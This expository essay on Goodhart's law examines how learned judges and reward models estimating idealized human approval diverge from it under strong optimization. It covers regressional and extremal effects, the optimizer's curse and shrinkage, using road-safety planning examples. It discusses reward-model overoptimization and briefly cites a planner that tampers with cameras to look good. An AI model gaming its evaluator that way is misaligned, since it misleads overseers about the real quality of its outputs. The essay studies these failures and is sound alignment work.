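# When learned estimates of human approval diverge from idealized human approval under strong optimization

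## What is being estimated, and what does it mean to optimize hard against the estimate?

Developers of AI systems often need a number for how good an output is. People can rate outputs, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes impressed by things they don't fully understand. Many developers therefore train a second model to predict human ratings, or ask a language model (a system like ChatGPT) to act as a judge. A more ambitious judge is meant to estimate what people would approve of if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought the matter through, rather than the ratings they actually give.

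A judge of this kind can be accurate on nearly everything it is tested on and still fail in use, because testers mostly look at typical outputs, while a system that optimizes against the judge searches for the rare outputs with the highest scores. How far the estimate diverges from its target on those outputs is partly a question of statistics and partly a question of how trained models behave in practice.

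### Idealized approval

The idea of idealized human approval is older than language models. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth published "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer", which Kawall calls perhaps the best-known explicit defence of ideal observer theory. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe explains that, for Firth, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and perceives everything, and Firth accepted that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God." Ben-Moshe thinks this goes too far, because nobody can tell how such a being would react or why its reactions should bind anyone. He doubts some of Kawall's replies to the worry about knowing how it would react.

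Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned a similar idea into a proposal for what an AI system should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but Yudkowsky calls B his volition, because Fred would pick B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they hope to be. At a short distance of extrapolation, the person would readily agree once someone explained the point, while at a long distance their present self would find the result incomprehensible. Two of his other terms describe problems with the target itself. "Spread" means that nobody can predict what the extrapolated person would want, and "muddle" means that the extrapolated person's wishes contradict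 each other. Statistical models of the problem usually leave out both because they treat idealized approval as a single number.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to define the idea exactly. His proposal is a version of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI system's values through what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of listing them directly. As the personal blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, Christiano's version uses a mathematical model of a single human brain in a specified environment, where it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the brain settles on. The post compares this goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which takes one line to define but which nobody can compute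 exactly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Christiano's *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, applies the same idea to single actions. It defines an action's value as how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. He thought judging actions was easier than judging whole possible worlds, since a person might have to become someone very different to evaluate a world, whereas actions are "close to home".

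All of these proposals define the target as how strongly people would approve of an outcome if they were fully informed and had reflected well. We call this idealized approval, or V. Firth, Yudkowsky and Christiano idealize people in different ways, so their versions of V may differ on some options.

### From the idea to a score

We cannot measure V directly. As Yudkowsky remarks, people have no display on the back of the neck that shows their volition, and the centuries of simulated reflection remain a thought experiment. A language model is an attractive substitute because it has learned from an enormous record of people arguing, giving reasons and changing their minds. We can also question it in ordinary words, and it can score thousands of options for less than it costs to convene one panel of citizens. In March 2023, Leike proposed in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that language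 models be used to build towards Yudkowsky's target. His reason was that AI systems already face value questions, such as whether to refuse a racist joke, and he expected them to face much weightier ones, such as which drugs are safe to approve.

The idea has had doubters from early on. In the online discussion *Alignment*, one commenter said that asking a model what a person would have wanted is a single-person version of Yudkowsky's scheme. Another comment is relevant to the problem with extremes. When nobody has yet produced something, such as blueprints for a working fusion power plant, the existing text about it is fictional or wrong, and a model that predicts that text well will reproduce its errors.

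Developers commonly get a score from a model either by prompting a general language model with the question and asking for a number, or by training a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared. Training usually fits the scores so that the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead then corresponds to about 73 percent of raters preferring A, and a three-point lead to about 95 percent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chat assistants, trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) groups this method with inverse reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization as methods that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well enough for a system to optimize it.

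Whichever way the score comes about, call it the learned estimate, or U. The difference between the two is the error, X:

X = U − V, or equivalently U = V + X.

The subtraction is meaningful only if U and V are on the same scale. It is convenient to rescale each so that its average over ordinary options is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, is 1.

A city might use a planner to reduce road deaths on a fixed budget. One language model drafts many policy proposals. A second model, the judge, reads each draft and estimates how strongly the city's residents would approve of the result if they knew all its consequences and had thought it over. The planner keeps the draft with the highest score. Developers train and check the judge on ordinary cases, which are the drafts the first model writes when nobody is selecting among them. Most drafts propose things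 like lower speed limits or better crossings. Suppose one instead replaces hospital reporting of injuries with a voluntary phone app, so that recorded injuries fall by half. If the judge scores it 2.5 and informed residents would score it −1, the judge's error is +3.5.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem with the same structure. In that problem, a planner searches for action sequences whose predicted camera footage looks good to people, and some of those sequences tamper with the cameras.

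### Checking the judge on ordinary cases

Nobody can observe V directly, so the city has to check the judge against something else. It could collect quick ratings from residents, or it could bring 300 of them together for a weekend with traffic engineers and detailed briefings, then record their considered verdicts. The weekend verdicts are presumably closer to V, but they also contain errors, and the judge and the residents may make the same error. If both overrate the app proposal, the city will mistake their agreement for evidence that the judge is accurate.

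The usual summary of such a check is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. With U and V on the scale above, it is the average of U multiplied by V over ordinary options. It approaches 1 when options that score high on one score proportionately high on the other, and developers would consider 0.9 a good result.

Because the correlation is an average, it depends mostly on the common options. Suppose it is 0.90000 over a million ordinary proposals, and one of them is changed into a disaster that the judge scores at +6 and that informed residents would put at −6. The product of those scores is −36, which lowers the average by only about 0.000036. The slightly wider spread of both variables lowers the correlation by almost as much again, to 0.89993. A test set of 10,000 rated proposals would almost certainly miss even this drop, because it has only about a 1 percent chance of containing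 a one-in-a-million disaster. A planner that drafts a million proposals has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, and it will nearly always select the disaster if it does, since the best of a million ordinary scores is usually a little under 5.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, stated the general principle that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He was describing relationships between monetary quantities that broke down when governments tried to steer by them. In the city's case, the regularity is the correlation between U and V, and the pressure is the planner's habit of keeping only the top score. Goodhart's law does not specify how much pressure is too much. It also covers mechanisms that behave quite differently. Ordinary chance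 error is enough to cause a shortfall, but a change in how U relates to V can do far more damage.

### Measuring the pressure

Selection strength can be measured by the fraction of ordinary options that would score as high as the chosen one, with smaller fractions meaning stronger selection. Because very small fractions are clumsy to compare, it is common to convert them to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction. Keeping the better of two drafts is 1 bit, and each doubling of the number of drafts adds another. Keeping the best of 1,000 is about 10 bits, and the best of a million is about 20. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9.

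If the city selects by drafting whole proposals, 20 bits of selection takes about a million drafts. Selecting paragraph by paragraph takes far less writing. Suppose a proposal has 50 paragraphs, each paragraph adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score, and the planner writes 16 versions of each paragraph and keeps the best. The planner has written 800 paragraphs, the equivalent of 16 proposals, but the assembled text will typically outscore all but about one in 10^35 ordinary proposals, which is roughly 117 bits of selection. Real scores do not add up so neatly, and the figure for a real judge would probably be lower. Even so, the number of drafts a system writes is a poor guide to how hard it has selected.

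### Three models of optimization

Researchers use three simplified pictures of an optimizer, mostly because each makes some calculation easy.

In *best of n*, the system draws n options independently from the ordinary distribution, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The city's planner works this way. Changing the scale of U doesn't affect which option the system keeps, as long as the ranking stays the same.

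In *threshold selection*, the system keeps every option that scores above some cutoff t, and the quantity of interest is the average V of those options. This setting has no n, so it is the natural one for studying what happens as t rises without limit. If one option in 1,000 clears the cutoff, the selection strength is again about 10 bits.

*Training with a KL penalty* changes the generator itself. The system starts with the original distribution of outputs, P, and trains towards a new one, Q, that earns higher scores. To stop Q from drifting off into nonsense, developers subtract a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P, or KL divergence for short. In bits this is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of log₂(Q/P), where Q and P stand for the probabilities of that output under the new distribution and the old. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The training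 objective is then

(average U under Q) − β × (KL divergence of Q from P),

where β sets the price of moving away. The best possible Q multiplies each option's original probability by 2^(U/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Every extra β points of score therefore double an option's odds, and a small β means hard optimization. Real training only approximates this solution.

KL divergence also puts all three on a common scale. Keeping the top one in 1,000 by a threshold gives a divergence of exactly the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, about 10 bits. Best of 1,000 gives about 8.5 bits, a little less because its winner sometimes falls outside the top thousandth.

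Measuring optimization by KL divergence hides a difference that matters for rare disasters. Under best of n, the chance of ending up with any particular option is at most n times its original probability. Thresholds impose a similar cap. A KL penalty doesn't, because it penalizes only the average departure from the original distribution. Suppose the original generator would write a certain proposal once in 10^30 drafts, and training raises that to one draft in 100 while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.9 bits, almost the same as for best of four, which would have produced that proposal at most four times in 10^30. Training with a KL penalty would make this change only if the judge's score for the proposal were extraordinarily high, so the risk depends heavily on how large the largest scores can get.

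## Why is the highest-scored option usually not the best one?

Suppose nobody has gamed the city's judge and it doesn't overrate any one kind of proposal. Its errors are random noise, too low as often as too high, and the same size for good proposals as for bad ones. The planner drafts a million proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner will still be worse than its score, and some other draft will usually be better.

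### The ellipse picture

Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* gives a well-known informal account of this pattern. The average NBA player is about 6'7", but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves aren't the best players of their time. The richest people tend to be very clever, but they aren't the cleverest.

One possible explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm, for instance if extremely tall players lose agility. Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common. In the terms of Goodhart's law, they would be extremal effects. But he finds the pattern in so many places that he doubts each case has its own trade-off, so he looks for a more general explanation.

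He starts with a scatter plot of two correlated quantities. The points roughly form a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. (The ellipse is a contour of equal density, and a few points lie outside it.) Because an ellipse has no sharp corner at the top right, its rightmost point is not its highest point.

If the judge's score (horizontal axis) and idealized approval V (vertical axis) both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and have correlation ρ, then on a contour whose maximum on each axis is c, the rightmost point is at (c, ρc) and the highest point is at (ρc, c). With ρ = 0.9 and c = 4.9, about what the best of a million options reaches, the rightmost point has a score of 4.9 and a V of 4.4, while the highest point has a score of 4.4 and a V of 4.9.

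The line that gives the average outcome for each value of the predictor runs through the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipse, with a slope of ρ. Lewis's original drawing ran it along the length of the ellipse at 45 degrees, which is too steep, and a commenter on *Why the tails come apart* spotted the mistake.

### Counting the candidates

Lewis explains the pattern in the ellipse by imagining that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are independent of each other. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, the most conscientious of them will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. Lewis estimates that around 500 people would then be at +3 in intelligence, although a normal curve gives closer to 400. The most conscientious of 400 people will typically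 be at about +3, for a total of 6. The average person at +4 in intelligence is richer than the average person at +3, but the richest person probably comes from the larger +3 group.

The judge's score has the same structure, with V in place of intelligence, the error X in place of conscientiousness, and the score U in place of wealth. Outstanding drafts are so rare that none is likely to have a very favourable error as well. Drafts that are merely very good are far more common, and a few will have errors favourable enough to score higher than the outstanding ones.

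Another commenter explored how much the size of the pool matters by comparing two hypothetical basketball teams. One team has the ten best players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34, and the other has the ten best among the next 100,000 tallest. The first pool is about four inches taller on average, but the second is a hundred times larger. The commenter estimated that the two teams would be about equally good.

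### The normal model

The argument becomes exact if V and X follow independent normal distributions, the model that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also analyse, among several others. Let V have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let X have mean 0 and standard deviation s. Because U is V plus independent noise, it must vary more widely than V, so it would be misleading to rescale both to a standard deviation of 1. U therefore stays in V's units here, and z stands for the same score measured in its own standard deviations:

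ρ = 1/√(1 + s²) and z = ρU

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an s of about 0.48, so the judge's typical error is about half the typical difference between a proposal and the average proposal.

Now take a draft with a score of u. Many combinations of quality and error add up to u, and the probability density of each combination is proportional to

exp(−½ [v² + (u − v)²/s²])

The density is highest where the bracket is smallest, which happens at v = u/(1 + s²), or ρ²u. A much better draft would be too rare, and a much worse one would need too rare an error. Since the distribution of V for a given score is itself normal, its peak is also its average:

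expected V = ρ² × U = ρ × z

With ρ = 0.9, on average 81 percent of a draft's score above the mean is real quality and 19 percent is error. The proportions are the same for a score of 1 and a score of 5. The V of individual drafts varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), about 0.44.

Lewis mistakenly equates the cosine of the angle between the two variables, and therefore the slope, with R-squared, the share of the variance that one variable accounts for. The slope in standard deviations is the correlation r. If r is 0.5, a predictor value of +4 gives an expected outcome of +2, and the predictor accounts for only a quarter of the variance. If R-squared is 0.5, r is about 0.71, and the expected outcome is about +2.8. The square belongs in the formula when the score is in V's units, because U is already larger than z by a factor of 1/ρ.

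This table applies the model to a judge with a correlation of 0.9, with every figure an average over many repetitions of the search.

| Drafts | Winner's score (U) | Winner's V | V of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The highest-scored of a million drafts is worth about 1 less than its score and about 0.5 less than the best draft. Both gaps grow in proportion to z. A high score partly reflects a favourable error, so the highest-scored option tends to have one. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. The formula relating U and V is the same across the whole range, and the shortfall at the top follows from it.

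Under this model, choosing from more drafts still raises the expected V, for any correlation above zero. But the gains diminish, because the highest of n normal values grows no faster than √(2 ln n). Going from a thousand drafts to a million adds about 1.5 to V, and going from a million to a billion adds about 1.1.

Improving the judge often helps much more than drafting more proposals. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with V gets an expected V of 2.4 when it chooses from a million drafts. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 gets the same result from about 175.

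The model also gives implausible figures under strong optimization. A planner that picks the best of 16 versions of each of 50 paragraphs can reach a z of about 12.5, for which the formula gives an expected V of about 11. There may be no road-safety proposal that informed residents would rate 11 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The calculation assumes that the relationship between U and V stays the same far beyond any draft that anyone has checked. Extremal Goodhart occurs when that relationship changes.

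### The chance of picking the very best

People can mean different things when they say "the tails come apart," because the top-scored option's V keeps rising. One exact claim is that the chance that it is also the truly best option goes to zero as the number of options grows.

The proof relies on asymptotic independence. Suppose U and V each have a cutoff that about one in n options exceeds. If U and V are asymptotically independent, the expected number of options, out of n, that exceed both cutoffs goes to zero as n grows. Srivastava (1967) showed that two variables are asymptotically independent if and only if the chance of being extreme on both shrinks faster than 1/n, and that correlated normal variables meet this condition. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that Sibuya had already proved the result for normal variables in 1960. The result holds for any correlation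 below 1, including 0.999.

Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, supply the link from cutoffs to winners. They wanted to know whether the heaviest rainfall at several weather stations came from a single storm. For two measures, the chance that the same observation is the highest on both is

n × (the average of F(U, V)^(n−1))

where F(u, v) is the probability that a random option is at or below u on one measure and at or below v on the other. Under mild conditions this chance settles to a limit as n grows, and the limit is zero exactly when the two maxima become independent. Stretching either scale makes no difference, because only the rankings matter.

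When scores correlate strongly with true value, the chance that the highest-scored option is the best one falls slowly as options are added. With two options and a correlation of 0.9, the higher-scored option is better 86 percent of the time. In Gwern's simulations, a judge with the same correlation picks the best of about 70 options half the time. For a million options, a direct calculation puts the chance of picking the best at about one in five.

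Asymptotic independence proves that the chance of the highest-scored option being the best one goes to zero as the number of options, n, grows. It doesn't prove Gwern's claim that the chance approaches 1/n, the chance from blind guessing. For normal variables with correlation ρ, the chance shrinks much more slowly, like n to the power −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) if we ignore logarithmic factors. For ρ = 0.9, the exponent is −1/19, and the chance with a million options is about one in five, which is about 200,000 times better than guessing.

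The city should not worry much about this chance because, as Gwern points out, it counts every outcome except the single best as a complete failure. Only about six of the million drafts would be better than one with a V of 4.4. A commenter on Lewis's essay conjectured that as the number of options grows, the top-scored option will fall in any fixed top percentile of true quality with near certainty, at least for distributions with thin tails and maybe for normal ones. The conjecture is correct in the normal model, because the winner's expected V rises without limit while the spread around it never exceeds a fixed size.

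### The correlation among the selected options

Under the normal model, the judge's scores rank drafts less accurately within the top-scored group than across all drafts. When the overall correlation is 0.9, the correlation is about 0.65 among the top tenth of drafts, 0.54 among the top hundredth, 0.47 among the top thousandth and 0.36 among the top millionth.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation goes to zero. If the city keeps a fraction α of the options, then for very small α the correlation is approximately

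1/(s × √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

The square root is roughly the cutoff in standard deviations, so the correlation falls about as fast as the cutoff rises, which is extremely slowly. The formula is exact only in the limit. For the top millionth, it gives a correlation of 0.44, while a full calculation gives 0.36.

The correlation falls because selection narrows the range of scores but doesn't reduce the variation in V among drafts with the same score. Among the top millionth of drafts, z has a standard deviation of only about 0.19, while V still has a standard deviation of 0.44 among drafts with the same score. An extra point of z still goes with an average increase of 0.9 in V, but few drafts in the group have scores close to a point apart.

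El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart" for cases where the correlation among the top options goes to zero, and they describe further optimization in these cases as useless. That description fits another of their examples, in which V has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, so V eventually stops improving. But in the normal case V keeps improving no matter how hard the selection, and they call the effect "very weak".

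Selecting on the score also creates a negative correlation between real quality (V) and error (X). In the city's case, the two are independent among all drafts, but their correlation is about −0.8 among the top thousandth, because drafts with less real quality needed a larger error to score that high. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* connected this effect with Berkson's paradox, which appears when people look only at cases with a high total. In an example from the same discussion, a school that admits students with similar total SAT scores will tend to find that those with better maths scores have weaker verbal ones, even though the two go together in the whole population.

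### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts met the same problem when they compared projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer’s Curse* that someone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer’s curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 alternatives, it is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

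Each estimate is right on average, so the disappointment comes from using the estimates to choose. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) shows that someone who settles on an alternative in advance has an expected regret of zero.

Disappointment is also smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If one project is far better than the others, it will probably win on merit, and the error in its estimate will be close to a typical one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's disappointment figures because of a simulation error, but this finding still held.

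Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at any scores, the decision maker writes down a prior, a distribution for how good the options are likely to be. They then combine the prior with each score to get a posterior mean, the expected true value given that score, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. In the normal model the posterior mean is ρ²U, so the city would lower a score of 5.4 to 4.4. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

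Someone who shrinks scores correctly expects no disappointment, however many options they search. An unbiased judge who scored the same proposal many times, with different errors each time, would be right on average. The city, however, knows only the score and has to estimate the proposal's value from it. Proposals that score 5.4 have an average V of 4.4. This holds even when 5.4 is the highest of a million scores, because the other drafts' scores carry no information about this draft's error.

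The correction is only as good as the prior and the estimate of the noise. Suppose the city believes its judge has a correlation of 0.95 when the truth is 0.9. It will shrink a score of 5.4 to 4.9 instead of 4.4 and still overestimate the option by half a standard deviation. A city could easily make this mistake if the residents in its test shared some of the judge's errors.

A hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the prior from the data, rather than from intuition, by treating the options as draws from a common distribution. Smith and Winkler used this approach, and according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, its author did too in an overlapping article a year later. The city could do something similar with ordinary drafts and its residents' considered verdicts.

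### Shrinking without changing the choice

If every score has the same amount of noise, shrinkage changes the value the city expects from a draft but not which draft it picks. Multiplying every score by 0.81 doesn't change the ranking, so the draft with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean. Lewis therefore concludes that the practical relevance is probably limited. Some other charity or career is probably better than the one you rate highest, but you don't know which, so "your best bet remains your estimate".

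The corrected number matters when the city compares the winner with something it knows well. Suppose a neighbouring city has run a scheme for years and everyone agrees that its V is 4.8. The planner's new proposal scores 5.4, so it looks better in a naive comparison. After shrinkage its expected V is only 4.4, so the city should copy its neighbour.

This comparison is a special case of unequal errors, since the known scheme has almost none. In general, the shrinkage factor for an option whose error has standard deviation s is 1/(1 + s²), so noisier scores shrink more. Suppose a lower speed limit near schools scores 3.0 and an unfamiliar road-pricing scheme scores 4.0. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for speed limits, because there is plenty of evidence about them, and 1.5 for road pricing. The speed limit's score shrinks to 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 and the pricing scheme's shrinks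 to 0.31 × 4.0, or about 1.2, so the speed limit now ranks higher.

Strong selection makes unequal errors much more harmful. Suppose that, in a million drafts, 999 of every 1,000 are familiar and have the smaller error, while the other is unfamiliar and has the larger error. V has the same distribution in both groups. The highest score among the familiar drafts averages 5.4, with an expected V of about 4.3. The highest score among the thousand unfamiliar drafts averages 5.8, with an expected V of 1.8. A planner that ranks by raw score will choose an unfamiliar draft more often than not, and when it does, it will lose more than half of the quality it could have had. A planner that shrinks each score by the right factor will nearly always choose a familiar draft.

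This requires knowing how noisy each score is, and a judge that returns a single number per draft doesn't show this. Mixing small and large errors also makes extreme errors more common than under a single normal curve, which is a step towards the heavy-tailed case.

### Is it just regression to the mean?

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be, on average, less extreme on a correlated one. Francis Galton's classic example is that very tall parents tend to have children who are less exceptionally tall. Readers of Lewis's essay have disagreed about whether it describes anything more than this. Some hold that tails coming apart, regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart are all names for essentially one phenomenon. Others think the interesting point is that the top options on one measure are different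 from the top options on the other.

One commenter on *Why the tails come apart* made a different complaint: the ellipse, the cosine and the phrase "regression to the mean" all restate the observation, and only the account that brings in the other factors explains it. The complaint seems fair, and it matters in practice. A city that knows only that scores regress can shrink them all by the same factor. If it also knows where the errors come from, it can tell which scores to shrink more.

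In the normal model, the highest-scored option's tendency to fall short of its score always occurs together with its tendency not to be the best option, because both follow from a correlation below 1. Outside that model, one can occur without the other. Another commenter simulated a predictor from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are far larger and more common than a normal curve's, and added ordinary noise to get the outcome. The largest predictor then very reliably belonged to the same case as the largest outcome, because the top case was so far ahead that the noise rarely displaced it. An option can fall short of its score and still be the best one available. Stretching the scores also changes the size of the shortfall but not which option comes first.

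*Why the tails sometimes don't come apart*, a reply to Lewis from May 2026, questions the assumption that the other factors are independent. Its main example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who invested his bodybuilding income in Santa Monica property, so success in one field made the next one easier. When extremes reinforce each other like this, the same person can top several lists. The author thinks that which pattern holds in a given case is an empirical question, and doesn't know which one AI training follows.

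The size of the shortfall depends on whether a judge's errors get smaller or larger as proposals get better. If the features that make a proposal excellent also make it easy to assess, the shortfall at the top will be smaller than the normal model predicts. If the best proposals tend to be unusual ones that the judge has little basis for scoring, the shortfall will be larger than the model predicts, and the judge may score the best proposals too low to choose them.

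## How is a change in the relationship different from ordinary noise?

In the normal model, the city can shrink every score by the same factor. Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection reaches proposals for which that factor no longer works.

Scott Garrabrant separated the two effects in 2017, when he listed at least four mechanisms that people were calling Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail. The shortfall in the normal model is the regressional type. In the extremal type, the proxy U takes extreme values in situations very different from the ordinary ones in which people saw it track the goal V. In the causal type, acting to raise U breaks its link with V. In the adversarial type, someone with other goals exploits the choice of U as the measure.

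Basketball is an example of the extremal type. Height helps players on average, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", would have struggled to play. A pituitary disorder made him that tall, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A line fitted to ordinary players would predict that he was the best player ever.

### Two ways the relationship can fail

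Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In "model insufficiency", one rule connects U and V everywhere, but people learned a simplified version that is accurate only near the cases they observed. In a "change in regime", people may have learned the correct rule for ordinary cases, but a different rule applies in more extreme ones. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design speed. Another is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

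The city could run into either case. Suppose most drafts lower a speed limit by five or ten miles an hour, and residents like the results. A judge might learn that lower is better and then give its highest score to a plan that limits all traffic to walking pace, which would be model insufficiency. The plan that replaces hospital reporting with a voluntary phone app is closer to a change in regime, because recorded injuries track real injuries as long as hospitals report them, and the plan ends that reporting.

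In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Garrabrant and Abram Demski compare the two main effects to interpolation and extrapolation. They consider the extremal effect especially worrying because it often gives little or no warning. The proxy may hold up under weak optimization, then break down when somewhat stronger optimization takes the system into a different domain.

### When the limit of what is possible decides

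Garrabrant's mathematical example keeps the normal model but limits which options can exist. U and V are correlated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only options within a distance R of the average are allowed, so U² + V² < R². If we sample more and more options and keep the one with the highest U, its V at first rises along with U. But U is largest near the point U = R, V = 0, so with enough samples the chosen option ends up close to that point and its V falls back toward 0.

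With a correlation of 0.9 and a limit of R = 5, the limit removes only about three in 10,000 options, and the correlation among the remaining options still rounds to 0.90. This table gives the score that one option in n reaches and the average V of options with that score.

| One option in | V without the limit | U with the limit | V with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
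| 1 million | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 10^22 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

V peaks at about 3.0 and then falls, while U keeps rising. This happens because, near the edge of the circle, U can increase only if V decreases. There, the shape of the boundary determines which option is selected, and the correlation no longer matters.

V declines slowly. Getting it down to 1.0 takes about 73 bits of selection, which a planner could reach by selecting paragraph by paragraph but not by selecting among whole proposals.

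### A curve that looks like a straight line

The circle is an artificial boundary, but the same thing can happen with a smooth rule and no boundary at all. Suppose the judge scores plans by how strictly they limit car traffic. Call the strictness x, and let nearly all ordinary drafts fall between 0 and 1. Informed residents would approve of a plan to the degree

V = x − x²/10

Early restrictions help a lot, later ones help less, and beyond x = 5 they do harm. The developers don't know this formula. They collect verdicts on plans spread evenly from 0 to 1, fit a straight line, and get

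U = 0.9x + 0.017

On that range, this judge is excellent by any usual standard. The correlation between U and V is 0.9996, and the largest error is about 0.017, while V runs from 0 to 0.9.

| Strictness x | Score U | Approval V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 18.0 | −20 | 38.0 |

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case of this failure in machine learning, where a developer assumes the relationship is a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection then moves towards regions where those terms matter. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a good linear fit there is weak evidence about the curve elsewhere.

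The rarer the strict plans are, the more selection it takes to reach the harmful region. If one draft in 100 goes beyond x = 1, and each further unit of x is 100 times rarer, V peaks at about 33 bits of selection, returns to zero at 66 and reaches −20 at 133.

The developers could not have found the problem by testing more carefully between 0 and 1. A second rule could match the true V up to x = 1 and then continue in a straight line, as 0.8x + 0.1. At x = 20, this rule gives +16.1 and the true V gives −20. Plans between 0 and 1 produce the same data under both rules, so every correlation, error rate or calibration curve computed from them is also the same. To distinguish the rules, the developers need either evidence from stricter plans or an assumption about how the curve continues.

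Someone willing to assume that V is a parabola could do better. With perfect measurements, three plans would be enough to recover the formula, but real verdicts are noisy. If each has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread of V among ordinary plans, then 1,000 verdicts aren't enough to tell the curve from a straight line. With 10,000, the 95 percent interval for V at x = 20 runs from about −50 to +10. That is a useful warning, but it depends entirely on V being a parabola.

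Similarly, a trained reward model's accuracy on ordinary data can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on data of a different kind. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the model with the highest prediction error (loss) on held-out data didn't suffer from overoptimization, while some models with lower losses did.

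### Comparing the two effects

| | Regressional Goodhart | Extremal Goodhart |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A high score partly reflects a lucky error | The top options follow a different rule |
| More data from ordinary cases | Shrinks the error and improves the correction | Helps a little if the model was too simple, and not at all if the regime changes |
| Shrinkage | Gives the right expected value | Applies a factor from the wrong region |
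| Size of the loss | With normal errors, part of the gain from selecting | Can be more than the whole gain |

The last row matters most to the city. With normal errors, a city that takes the top-scored of a million drafts loses only about a tenth of what it could have had, and still does much better than picking at random. But in the traffic example, a planner that pushes x to 20 ends up 20 points below the plan that does nothing.

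How far V can fall depends on how bad the worst possible state is. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives a small example based on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The world has two good features, a and b, and true value is their sum. Limited resources keep 2^a + 2^b at or below 20, and neither feature can go below 0. The best achievable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.6. An optimizer that measures only a will push b down to 0 and a up to about 4.25, so the total is also about 4.25.

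Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best achievable state, which is about 2.4 here, from the loss relative to the status quo, which depends on where the world started. From a starting point of 3 and 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. From 2 and 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so even this crude optimization is better than doing nothing. The floor under b limits the damage. If b could fall to −10, the same optimizer would reach a total of about −5.7.

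### Why a correction learned from ordinary cases fails

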